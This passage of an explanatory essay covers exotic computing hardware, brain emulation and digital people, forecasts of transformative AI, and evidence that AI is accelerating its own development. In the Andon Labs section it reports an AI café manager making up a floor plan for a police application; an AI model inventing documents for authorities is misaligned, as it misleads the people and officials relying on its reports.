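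Optical chips do similar sums with light. An interferometer splits a beam and recombines it, and the settings along its two paths determine how much light comes out. A mesh of interferometers can multiply a list of numbers by a table of weights as the light passes through. In 2025, the company Lightmatter reported a processor that performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, or roughly 0.8 trillion per watt, which is close to the theoretical maximum for an A100.

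Light carries data well but is hard to store, so optical processors rely on electronic memory and have to convert signals between light and electricity. Their components are also much larger than transistors, because light's wavelength limits how small they can be. Optics may therefore help more with the links between chips, which slow large brain simulations, than with simulating neurons.

### Superconducting and reversible circuits

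Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance. Their basic switch, the Josephson junction, uses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules each time it flips, about 70 times the Landauer limit at body temperature. Ordinary digital chips use 100,000 to a million times the limit for each bit they erase.

Most of these circuits work at about 4 degrees above absolute zero, and the energy needed to cool them offsets much of their advantage. Even an ideal refrigerator would need 74 joules to move one joule of heat from that temperature to a warm room, and real ones need several hundred or more. The circuits are also hard to pack densely, and fast memory that works in the cold is scarce. A superconducting processor that a team in Yokohama reported in 2020 had about 20,000 junctions, a millionth of the transistor count of the GPU that Carlsmith used for comparison.

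Reversible computers would get below the Landauer limit by not erasing bits. The program has to keep enough information to run each step backwards, and the circuit has to recover the energy in its wires instead of turning it into heat. Charging a wire ten times more slowly wastes about a tenth as much energy. Slow circuits can compensate by working in parallel, which suits a brain model with billions of neurons.

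The possible energy saving is enormous, since Carlsmith's GPU uses about a billion times the Landauer limit for each floating-point operation. But Frank told an interviewer in 2014 that the necessary engineering would make today's best devices look as crude as stone tablets. The saving is still theoretical and hasn't been measured on any brain model.

### Noise and living cells

Thermodynamic computers make use of random motion that ordinary chips use energy to suppress. Designers connect the circuits so that heat makes the voltages fluctuate in a chosen pattern, and the computer reads those voltages as random samples. These computers could suit AI programs that generate images from noise, or brain models in which ion channels open at random.

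The working devices are small. In 2025, the company Normal Computing reported a board with eight connected circuits that could draw random samples and invert small matrices. That year, another company, Extropic, projected that its design could generate simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. The figure came from a model of a future machine, and the test was much simpler than what commercial image generators do.

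Some laboratories use living neurons instead of imitating them. They grow the cells on a grid of electrodes that stimulate them and record their spikes. In 2022, a team led by the Australian company Cortical Labs connected about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The electrodes signaled the ball's position to the cells, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. Within minutes, the cells became somewhat better at hitting the ball.

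The cells use very little energy, but the equipment that feeds, warms and records them uses far more. The cells also die, and no two cultures are alike. The main weakness for brain emulation is that nobody can load a scan into living cells, because that would mean growing particular synapses with particular strengths. A culture therefore can't run a brain model, though it might supply measurements for one.

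### What cheaper or faster hardware would change

These machines could change the cost, power use and speed of a brain simulation, but nothing suggests that they could compute something an ordinary computer can't. In the cortex benchmark, servers, GPUs and SpiNNaker all ran the same network and produced matching statistics. This also applies to analog chips, because noise limits their precision. Exotic hardware can also be slower than an ordinary processor running a good program. *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) found that an ordinary processor solved a set of physics equations 10 to 20 times faster than Loihi 2, but estimated that Loihi 2 used much less energy.

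The savings could still matter a great deal. Suppose a human brain handles 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second, in the middle of Carlsmith's range. If each event took as much energy as in the benchmark, a spiking model running in real time would draw 7.4 megawatts on GPUs like the RTX 4090 and 1.3 megawatts on Graphcore's chips. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $740 an hour on the GPUs and $130 an hour on Graphcore's chips. A machine as efficient as the brain would use about a fifth of a cent of electricity an hour. More detailed models would cost more to run on any digital machine.

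Speed matters most for studying learning, which can take months or years. At the Graphcore record of 22.7 times real time, simulating a year of activity in that small piece of cortex takes 16 days. At the speed of BrainScaleS, it would take less than an hour, if the machine could hold the whole network and apply the right rules for changing its synapses.

An AI system that only has to match a brain's abilities could use far less power than a simulation. In a comment on his post *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell estimated that a neural network the size of a brain could run on about a kilowatt if programmers knew the right algorithms. That is 50 times what a brain uses, but the electricity would cost about 10 cents an hour.

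## What a close simulation of a person would change

Cheaper hardware would matter most for a model that could learn and work as a particular person does, because whoever ran it could copy it like any other file.

Karnofsky calls these simulated minds digital people. In Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, he says they could copy themselves, speed up or slow down, and live in surroundings that programmers control completely. They wouldn't need bodies for most office jobs. According to Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, a simple virtual office with a keyboard and a screen would be enough for remote work, and digital people could probably learn to steer robots.

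Some copies might be needed only temporarily. Someone with a hard problem could make hundreds of copies, have each try a different approach, and keep the most successful one. The others could retire to a pleasant virtual life at a slow speed. If the cost of running a mind is proportional to its speed, a retired copy running at a thousandth of normal speed costs a thousandth as much, although a year of its life takes a thousand calendar years.

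Copying would also make new kinds of experiment possible. To find out whether meditation helps people, researchers now recruit a large group, assign half at random to meditate, and hope that other differences average out. A digital person could make one copy that meditates for several years at high speed and another that doesn't, then compare them. Researchers would still need more than one pair, because small differences in experience unrelated to meditation can also make identical minds diverge.

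The same control would make abuse easy. The owner of a server could change everything its inhabitants see and feel, force them to work, or reset their world whenever they tried to replace its ruler. Karnofsky thinks digital people would need basic legal rights from the start. With those rights, they could live without disease, hunger or violence.

### What a thousand copies could produce

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out how copying would affect wages. Suppose a simulated contract lawyer is willing to make a copy whenever the copy could pay for its own hardware, perhaps through a loan, and still find life worth living. The lawyer keeps making copies until pay falls to the lowest level a new copy would accept. Even if most simulated lawyers refused to make copies, a few willing ones could lower pay across the profession, and many of the lawyers still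 working might be copies of one person.

Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job would fall to roughly

w = h + T / n + p

where h is the cost of running the mind, T is the cost of training it, n is the number of trained copies, and p is whatever extra payment it takes to get two productive minds to compete for the job.

Suppose training a worker costs $500,000 and running a simulation of that worker costs $10 for each hour it experiences. An employer makes 1,000 copies and runs them at ten times human speed. If each copy works 2,000 hours in every year it experiences, it works 20,000 hours in a calendar year. Together, the copies work 20 million hours, as much as 10,000 people. Training adds $500 per copy, or 2.5 cents an hour over the first year, so the work costs about $10.03 an hour plus p. Training 10,000 people separately would cost $5 billion.

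Running the copies faster wouldn't make their work cheaper if, as Hanson (2016) expected in *The Age of Em*, hardware costs rise in proportion to speed. For the same money, 10,000 copies at human speed would do as many hours of work as 1,000 copies at tenfold speed. Speed helps with work that has to happen in order. A ten-year research project consisting only of thinking would take one year at tenfold speed, but if half of those ten years went on waiting for laboratory experiments, it would take five and a half.

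The copies also need equipment, materials and energy. A standard economic model makes output Y depend on equipment K, labour L and a productivity factor A:

Y = A × K¹ᐟ³ × L²ᐟ³

The exponent on labour is about two thirds, which matches labour's share of income in rich countries. In this model, 10,000 times as much labour with the same equipment produces only about 460 times as much output. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* similarly argues that AI workers might multiply faster than machines and buildings and so push wages down. Karnofsky expected digital people to overcome much of this shortage of equipment by designing better computers, solar panels and mining robots.

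Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that such an economy would grow much faster than today's because factories can build computers faster than families and schools can raise workers, and because computers get cheaper faster than the economy grows. He also noted that growth became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. Another jump in that range would cut the world economy's doubling time from about 15 years to between three weeks and three months, somewhat longer than Hanson's estimate of a week to a month. Two past jumps are weak evidence for the size of a third, so the argument about how quickly factories could make workers is the stronger reason to expect faster growth.

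Econlib (2016) objected that Hanson often predicts simulated workers' behaviour from how people usually behave, even though he expects employers to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. If employers chose humble workaholics with little personal life, ordinary human behaviour would be a poor predictor of theirs.

### How the answer depends on the hardware

A simulation on ordinary computers would be easy to copy and back up. Sending a 3,000-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take almost three days. Storing a backup would cost $60,000 a month at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month.

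Running the copies would cost far more, at least at first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 LessWrong memo, estimated that one emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory, and would cost $40,000 an hour to run. A thousand copies would need 20 million chips, about half of the memo's forecast for the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026.

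These copies couldn't run at ten times human speed either. The model updates its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, so at tenfold speed it has to finish each update in 10 microseconds, but the arithmetic alone takes about 11 microseconds. The memo put the practical limit at about five times human speed.

An unknown quantum state would be a more basic obstacle. If a person's skills depended on one, engineers could move it to another machine but could not copy it, because of the no-cloning theorem. Training would produce only one worker, so its cost could not be spread across many copies. Nobody could make a backup before a dangerous task or compare two identical copies. Theft would be less of a threat, however, because a thief would get only one mind. Hanson worried in 1994 that pirates who stole one copy of a mind could force millions of duplicates to work as slaves.

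There is little reason to expect this obstacle. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about long-term memory. Asked what someone would need, besides a static snapshot of a brain's structure, to read out a memory, only 5.2% chose quantum-level properties, while 46.5% chose measurements of changing neural activity. According to *Structural brain preservation*, survivors of near-drowning keep their memories and personalities, and so do patients whom surgeons cool until the brain's electrical activity stops.

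Rare hardware could also limit copying. If emulation needed a machine that only a few governments or companies could build, they would decide whom to copy, how fast each copy ran and when it stopped. Regulators could inspect a few machines more easily than millions of private servers, any of which might hold a stolen copy of someone's mind. But a digital person with a cruel owner would have very few other machines to move to.

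The table shows how much labour the trained worker could supply in one year on different hardware. The second row uses the memo's estimates, and the others use assumed figures.

| Hardware | Copies | Speed compared with a person | Worker-years of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, fast ordinary computers | 1,000 | 10 times | 10,000 |
| 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 | 20 | 5 times | 100 |
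| Ordinary computers that run a hundred times slower than a brain | 1,000 | 0.01 times | 10 |
| Ten rare machines | 10 | 1 times | 10 |
| One quantum computer holding an unknown state | 1 | 10 times | 10 |

### Whether it would be conscious, and who it would be

A simulation could do a person's work without having any experiences. It could also have experiences without being the same person as the original.

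On the functionalist view, consciousness depends on how a system processes information, not on what it is made of. Karnofsky defends this view on Cold Takes with a thought experiment. Engineers replace one of a person's neurons with an electronic device that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person behaves as before. The engineers then replace the other neurons one by one. If the person noticed their experience fading, they could say so, but the setup rules out any change in behaviour. Karnofsky concludes that the finished electronic brain would be as conscious as the original.

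A critic can accept all of this argument's claims about behaviour and still reject its conclusion, because the setup guarantees that the person will keep saying nothing has changed, but not that this is true. Karnofsky answers that the copy would have the same reasons as the original for believing itself conscious, so he would have no rational basis for rejecting the copy's belief while trusting his own.

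*Biostasis*, a research roadmap for preserving and possibly reviving people, describes the opposing view that a conscious emulation needs parts that physically affect one another as the parts of a brain do. This might require neuromorphic chips. On a GPU, a simulated neuron is a set of numbers that a program reads and updates. On an analog machine such as BrainScaleS, it is a circuit with its own changing voltage. Both machines could run the same model and give the same answers, but perhaps only the analog one would be conscious. Under Ned Block's biological theory, probably neither would be conscious, and David Pearce would require quantum coherence.

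Behavioural tests can't settle this disagreement, because the machines would behave alike. Someone could therefore want exotic hardware for a simulated person even if an ordinary computer reproduced everything that person would say and do. The choice of hardware might determine whether the simulated person could suffer or enjoy life, but it would make little difference to the economy. Karnofsky expected unconscious digital people to be as productive as conscious ones, and to insist that they were conscious.

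Identity raises separate problems. Suppose engineers make 1,000 copies of someone one morning. Each copy remembers the same childhood and has an equal claim to be that person, but by evening each has had a different day. Each copy may count as a continuation of the original if survival depends on memory and personality, but is a new person if survival depends on keeping the same living brain.

The difference matters most for temporary copies. Hanson expected them to see their ending as something they would not remember, rather than as death. A copy that regarded itself as a new person might see it as being killed. Courts would also have to decide which copies to punish for a crime that one of them committed. If engineers could move a person's quantum state but not copy it, only one being could claim to be the original person, but it would still be unclear whether that person had survived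 the move.

### When emulation might arrive

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 random scenarios to estimate when a human emulation might arrive. Each scenario has dates for when computers become powerful enough, when scanners become good enough, and when neuroscientists can turn a scan into a working model. Emulation arrives on the latest of the three. The scenarios vary in the level of detail simulated, centered on detailed electrophysiology, and in the computing budget, from $1 million to $1 billion.

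If emulation ever arrives, Sandberg's model gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2053, 50% by 2064 and 75% by 2080. In a fifth of the scenarios, computers never become powerful enough. Different data on computer prices raised that share to 51%, but moved the median date only to 2059. Most of the inputs were Sandberg's own guesses, and he warned readers not to put much trust in the predictions.

The model is more useful for showing why it matters which obstacle is overcome last. If that is hardware, as it was in 56% of scenarios, a million dollars buys at most one emulation running at human speed. If it is neuroscience, computers may already be so cheap that a million dollars buys hundreds of emulations, or in extreme cases billions, and the economy changes suddenly. The present shortage of biological data makes neuroscience more likely to come last than the model's 35% implies.

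Neuroscientists expect a longer wait. The median respondent in the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave a 50% chance of emulating a roundworm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, and a 10% chance of emulating a human by 2075. Only 7% of the general group and 12% of the memory specialists replied, so the sample may not be typical.

Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, is more optimistic. He wrote in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that a human emulation would probably arrive in the next few decades. By a simple extrapolation, the first human wiring map would cost about $100 billion, and each later one tens of billions. At those prices, very few people could have their brains scanned, and most digital people might be copies of those few.

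Learning is a major gap in present models. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of a fly's 139,255 neurons that made a simulated body walk and groom itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the model cannot form memories. A human emulation with the same defect couldn't learn a job, so it couldn't be the worker in Hanson's argument.

Hanson also assumed that emulation would arrive when other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human level. The LessWrong memo expects human-level AI to come first, probably within five to ten years. The memo estimates that a human emulation would then take at least another six months, and more likely over a year, even with help from such AI. Laboratory-grown neurons need one to three months to mature, researchers would want to test the whole process on mice, and scanning a human brain in a year would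 take about 16,000 microscopes.

Emulations would then have to compete with that AI. At the memo's prices, an hour of an emulation's work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Engineers might compress an emulation into a much cheaper program, but an AI designed for a task wouldn't have to imitate the parts of a brain the task doesn't use. The memo therefore predicts that emulations would be worth running only when a task needs a particular human mind.

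Karnofsky expected advanced AI to speed up science so much that digital people could follow within decades, so his case for digital people doesn't depend on emulation coming first.

### Whether the research could do harm

Some people who worry about the risks of AI oppose emulation research, even though they think a finished emulation could help by combining great ability with human values. They expect researchers to understand some of the brain's methods of learning and reasoning long before anyone can model a whole brain, and they worry that AI developers could use those methods to build more capable systems that lack human values.

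Using machine learning to fill gaps in a brain model would add to the danger, because the result might work well while thinking less and less like a person. These critics also don't expect a project needing so many years and specialists to keep its discoveries secret. They make a partial exception for mapping the brain's wiring, which reveals less about how the brain learns.

The LessWrong memo replies that neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. It traces the original idea of neural networks and one design for processing images to brain research, but not most later advances, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It credits neuroscience with about 3% of AI progress and estimates that $100 million would be about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience spending. Multiplying the two gives 0.2%, so the money would bring advanced AI closer by less than a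 day for each year until it arrives. With more generous assumptions, the figure rises to about four days.

Critics answer that brain research has contributed little because it is still at an early stage. Researchers who came close to a whole emulation would know much more about how people think, so past contributions may be a poor guide to future ones. This objection is fair, because the memo's average could hide a small chance of a very large effect.

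How much that chance matters depends on timing. If AI developers get stuck before they reach human-level systems, a discovery about how brains learn could give them the idea they were missing. If they reach that level first, partial emulations will probably come too late to do much harm, and whole-brain emulations will probably come too late to help make the first human-level systems safe.

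## Whether AI with very large effects needs any of this hardware

The companies that lead AI development train neural networks on ordinary chips rather than copying brains, mostly without knowing how a brain would do the same task. Forecasters still use the brain, the only proven example of general intelligence, to estimate roughly how much computing a machine might need to match it.

### The brain as a yardstick

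In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when a developer could afford to train a transformative model. Her method, called biological anchors, takes little from the brain except its computing power, for which she drew on Carlsmith's estimates. The method then assumes that developers train the model by brute-force trial and error, as Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI*.

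In the main version of the method, the computing needed for training is

C = F × D × H

where F is the number of operations the model performs for each second of experience, D is the number of examples it learns from, and H is the length of each example in seconds. A second of experience is as much data as a person takes in each second, or three to four words of reading. Cotra worked through the following steps:

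1. For F, she took the brain's FLOP/s and multiplied it by about ten, in case engineers' designs are less efficient than evolution's.
2. For D, she used scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the size of a network and the amount of data it needs.
3. For H, she asked how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once, while one that plans research projects might have to wait months.
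4. She multiplied the three numbers and estimated when a developer could pay for that much computing.

A model that performs 10¹⁶ operations per second of experience and needs 10¹⁴ examples would take 10³² FLOP to train if each example lasts 100 seconds, and 10³⁷ FLOP if each lasts 10⁷ seconds, or about four months. Cotra considered this length, H, the largest source of uncertainty. It depends largely on whether long tasks break down into short ones, as when a model writes an essay by repeatedly adding a good next sentence.

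She therefore used three ranges for H and added three anchors based on other comparisons. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* gives these medians and weights:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computing as a brain does from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Each example lasts up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
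| Genome | The model has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Each example lasts from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Each example lasts from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computing as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

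Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years before levelling off. She also assumed that developers would never spend more than 1% of the largest economy's GDP on one model. Her calculation gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The results varied widely under other assumptions she considered plausible. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her estimates for 2036 ran from 2% to 45%, with a best guess of 18%.

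Because of this spread, Karnofsky argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on Cold Takes, that the method is better at setting limits than at picking a year. Even its extreme estimates were amounts of computing that someone could probably afford this century.

### How the 2020 forecast has fared

Cotra was roughly right about spending and chip prices but badly wrong about algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports John Crox's comparison of her assumptions with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra expected better algorithms to make each unit of computing about 1.3 times as useful every year, but the real figure was about 3. Developers' effective computing power, which also includes growth in the computing itself, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

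Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on image recognition, where the computing needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Progress on that old, easy task turned out to be a poor predictor of progress on the hardest tasks. She had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

The error compounds quickly. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 10²³ FLOP. Six years of 3.6-fold annual growth would have brought the largest training runs to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms, while 10.7-fold annual growth brings them to 1.5 × 10²⁹, almost 700 times more. Developers would reach the medium-horizon anchor in about 2041 at the slower rate and in 2031 at the faster one. At the faster rate, they would also have passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025 without producing transformative AI, which supports Cotra's decision to give that anchor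 little weight.

When Crox put the new data into an updated version of Cotra's model, its estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten concludes that her headline date is no longer plausible. But Cotra was forecasting AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which could come years after human-level AI, so it is too early to say how far off her date was.

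None of the unexpected progress came from exotic hardware. So far, the existing approach has improved faster than Cotra expected. Epoch AI's account of Cotra's model listed optical computing among the new approaches she had left out. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that someone would find a new approach long before the 2050s.

### What AI on ordinary chips can do

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, notes that it was an ordinary language model with no special training in mathematics and no mathematical software. It worked methodically through possible approaches until it found one that succeeded, which used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. A human mathematician had started on the same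 approach but gave up because it was too laborious.

Wiblin was a little surprised in July that AI had not achieved more in mathematics. By November, an AI system had also proved the long-open Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

Progress in software is easier to measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates a task's difficulty by how long it would take a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes about half the time. In January 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released in February reached about 12 hours. She then wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecast had been much too low, and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

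These measurements are rough. The February model's horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least once. By July, according to Wiblin, the best models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, the longest METR's tests could measure.

AI also writes most of the code at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the head of its coding product put the share at "pretty much 100%" in January, while Wiblin cites a company figure of 80%. Both figures overstate how much of the company's research AI has taken over, because writing code is only part of the work, and staff spend less of their time on it as AI writes more of the code.

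Wiblin gives other reasons to be cautious about the software results. METR compares models with people who have never seen the code before, and an employee who knew it well might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time. Also, a model succeeds 50% of the time on tasks at its time horizon, but by METR's rule of thumb it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the second group, so an employer would still need people.

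### Whole jobs

Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI includes systems that could do most jobs that existed in 2016. AI looks much weaker by that standard, because most jobs involve vague goals, other people and unexpected problems.

Wiblin collected several tests of this kind of work. In one, a simulated vending-machine business, models started with $500 and finished with about $10,000. Models a year earlier had finished with about $1,000. The test's designers thought a good human player would make more than $60,000. Another test simulated a month of office work with thousands of disorganised files, and the best model fully completed about 3% of the tasks.

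Andon Labs has gone further and put AI in charge of real businesses. Its AI manager opened a café in Stockholm, hired two baristas and arranged the electricity. It also bought 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them, sometimes failed to order food, and made up a floor plan for an application to the police. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Most new cafés run by people fail too, so the mistakes are better evidence of the AI's ability than the loss is.

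Models have improved on the same tests. Earlier ones soon lost track of the task, while the 2026 models kept a café open. Wiblin found no test that could show whether AI was improving faster at tidy tasks or at messy ones, and considered this one of the most important unanswered questions in forecasting.

Customers' spending is better evidence that AI is already useful at work. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May, and Wiblin estimated that the company charged more than twice what it cost to answer each request. He also cited a Redwood Research analysis of METR's software tasks, which found that AI cost about 3% as much as a person doing the same work.

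Even very capable AI could take years to change the economy. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread through workplaces after they became useful for most jobs. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* suggests about ten years for AI, because it has spread faster so far and could help with its own adoption.

### AI speeding up its own development

AI could have very large effects without every office adopting it if it first sped up AI research. METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks, with access to internal data and staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of this acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth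 in computing power had not caused the acceleration.

People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but the answers don't necessarily conflict with a twofold acceleration. If employees' own work takes up 55% of a project and waiting for experiments takes the other 45%, doing that work 12 times faster makes the whole project about twice as fast.

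The estimate has other weaknesses. It depends on tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the evidence could help other companies go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

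Much of the evidence for the acceleration comes from models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts METR's conclusion but notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump rather than a lasting change in pace.

### Two forecasts

The forecasting group AI Futures Project moved its predicted dates much earlier in response to METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that an AI system able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

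The group calculated that AI alone had raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. If total progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.7, of the old rate. Less than three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%.

The group then extended recent trends in several ways. Most of its simple methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for when AI would replace top researchers. A fuller model, which lets automation speed up further automation, gave a median of February 2027. Several of the methods use data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The group's forecasts have also changed quickly. In February 2026, it had found that progress was about two-thirds as fast as it had expected, and Observer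 reported that its forecast for human-level AI had moved to between 2029 and 2032.

Wiblin's forecast, recorded in July, was more cautious. He thought fully automated AI research was imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. Nobody knows whether a system that is excellent at coding but mediocre at choosing research questions could improve itself without people. METR's later findings strengthen the case for the earlier dates, but they don't resolve this, because Anthropic's staff were still making many of the choices.

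Neither forecast depends on a brain emulation or a quantum computer. Anyone who thinks transformative AI needs one or the other has to show that AI progress on ordinary chips will stop, either because some mental ability is beyond any machine that uses them or because the resources will run out.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Roger Penrose argues that no computer program can match human understanding. His argument rests on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any set of axioms and rules, F, that a computer could apply and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to write a statement about whole numbers, G, that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F could prove G, then G would be false and F would have proved a falsehood. So if F proves only truths, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

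Penrose, building on an earlier argument by the philosopher John Lucas, applied this to mathematicians:

1. Suppose that some program F captures all the reasoning by which mathematicians can establish truths about arithmetic.
2. Mathematicians can see that their own methods lead only to truths, so they can see that F proves only truths.
3. They can therefore see that G is true.
4. F cannot prove G, so it does not capture all their reasoning after all.

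Penrose took this to mean that the brain uses non-computable physics, the idea behind Orch OR.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the usual reply in 1960, which is that mathematicians don't know what the second step requires them to know. Gödel's theorem shows only that if F is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself, then G is true. A computer using F can prove this too. To do better than the computer, a person must also know that F is consistent. If F described the reasoning of a whole brain, it might be far too complicated for anyone to check.

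People also make mistakes, and Gödel's theorem doesn't limit a program that sometimes asserts falsehoods. Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their mistakes, so the argument should apply to the results they would accept after careful checking. In a later version, he imagined mathematicians who suppose that they are a particular program and derive a contradiction. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from their certainty that their own reasoning is sound. Such certainty leads to a contradiction for any sufficiently capable reasoner, whether or not it is a computer, so the contradiction doesn't show that the mathematicians aren't computers.

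A computer can also add G as an axiom, which gives it a stronger system. That system has its own unprovable statement, but a person who sees that one such statement is true has not shown that they can do the same for every possible program. Turing made much the same point in 1950, when he wrote that outwitting one machine does not mean outwitting all of them at once.

AI's recent proofs don't refute Penrose. He never denied that a computer listing every possible proof from standard axioms would eventually find any theorem that has one. His claim is about the full range of what people can understand. But the proofs do show that a program on ordinary chips can find results that experts had tried and failed to find for years. Even if some mathematical research needs an insight that no program can have, solving those problems didn't. Developing a drug or a better battery seems even less likely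 to need it.

### Pearce's argument from the unity of experience

David Pearce's argument is about the unity of conscious experience. Someone watching a red ball roll past sees a single moving red object, even though different groups of neurons respond to its colour, shape and motion. The binding problem is the question of how these features come together. Signals between neurons could explain how the brain coordinates a response to the ball. Pearce thinks they cannot explain why there is one experience of it instead of many tiny, separate ones, just as passing messages around a crowd doesn't give the people in it a single shared experience.

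He sees an entangled quantum state as a natural candidate because it isn't just a collection of separate parts. He accepts that such states in the brain would be extremely brief, but proposes that experience is a rapid succession of them, so Tegmark's calculation doesn't directly refute him. In his view, a digital computer is like the crowd, however cleverly people program it.

This could be right about consciousness, since nobody has a conclusive test for it. But he also predicts that digital computers will never efficiently do the real-world tasks that depend on unified experience. That prediction can be tested, and current AI already makes it harder to defend. For example, an AI agent writing a large program has to combine a request, thousands of lines of code and a series of error messages into one consistent plan.

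The café's AI manager failed by forgetting deadlines and buying things it couldn't use, not by failing to connect the features of an object. Its failure therefore gives little support to Pearce's prediction, even though running a café is a messy real-world task that AI does badly. Models on the same kind of hardware have also become better at such work. To make the prediction useful, Pearce's supporters would need to name a task that requires unified experience before AI succeeds at it. Otherwise, whenever AI succeeds at a task, they can say that the task didn't require unified experience.

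### Heninger's distinction

Jeffrey Heninger thinks emulating a human brain on an ordinary computer is impossible, but he doesn't conclude that AI on such computers is harmless. Writing for AI Impacts, he says AI that can do everything people can is more plausible than emulation, though still extraordinarily difficult or impossible. He thinks AI will struggle to choose its own goals, invent new kinds of skill and respond to completely new situations. He considers transformative AI much more plausible than either emulation or AI that can do everything people can, though still very difficult.

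Heninger uses "transformative AI" unusually, to mean AI that could threaten humanity's existence. A system that helped someone create a deadly virus could meet his definition without changing how most people work. A system that safely doubled the speed of science could meet Karnofsky's definition but not his. Heninger's view therefore gives only limited support to the claim that AI can transform the economy without a copied brain. He expected AI to spread widely without much effect on most people's lives, because earlier advances in information technology had done little for productivity.

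He regards killing everyone as very hard, but easier than reproducing everything people can do. This distinction still undermines the argument that AI must be limited if emulation is impossible. The same reasoning applies to useful work, since a machine can be much better than people at research without sharing all their abilities.

Some of Heninger's other expectations look weaker now. He wrote before AI agents could complete day-long software tasks, and he thought it fairly unlikely that AI would improve itself. METR's findings suggest that AI is already speeding up the work of the people who build it, though they don't show it improving itself without them.

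### Whether chips, power or money will run out

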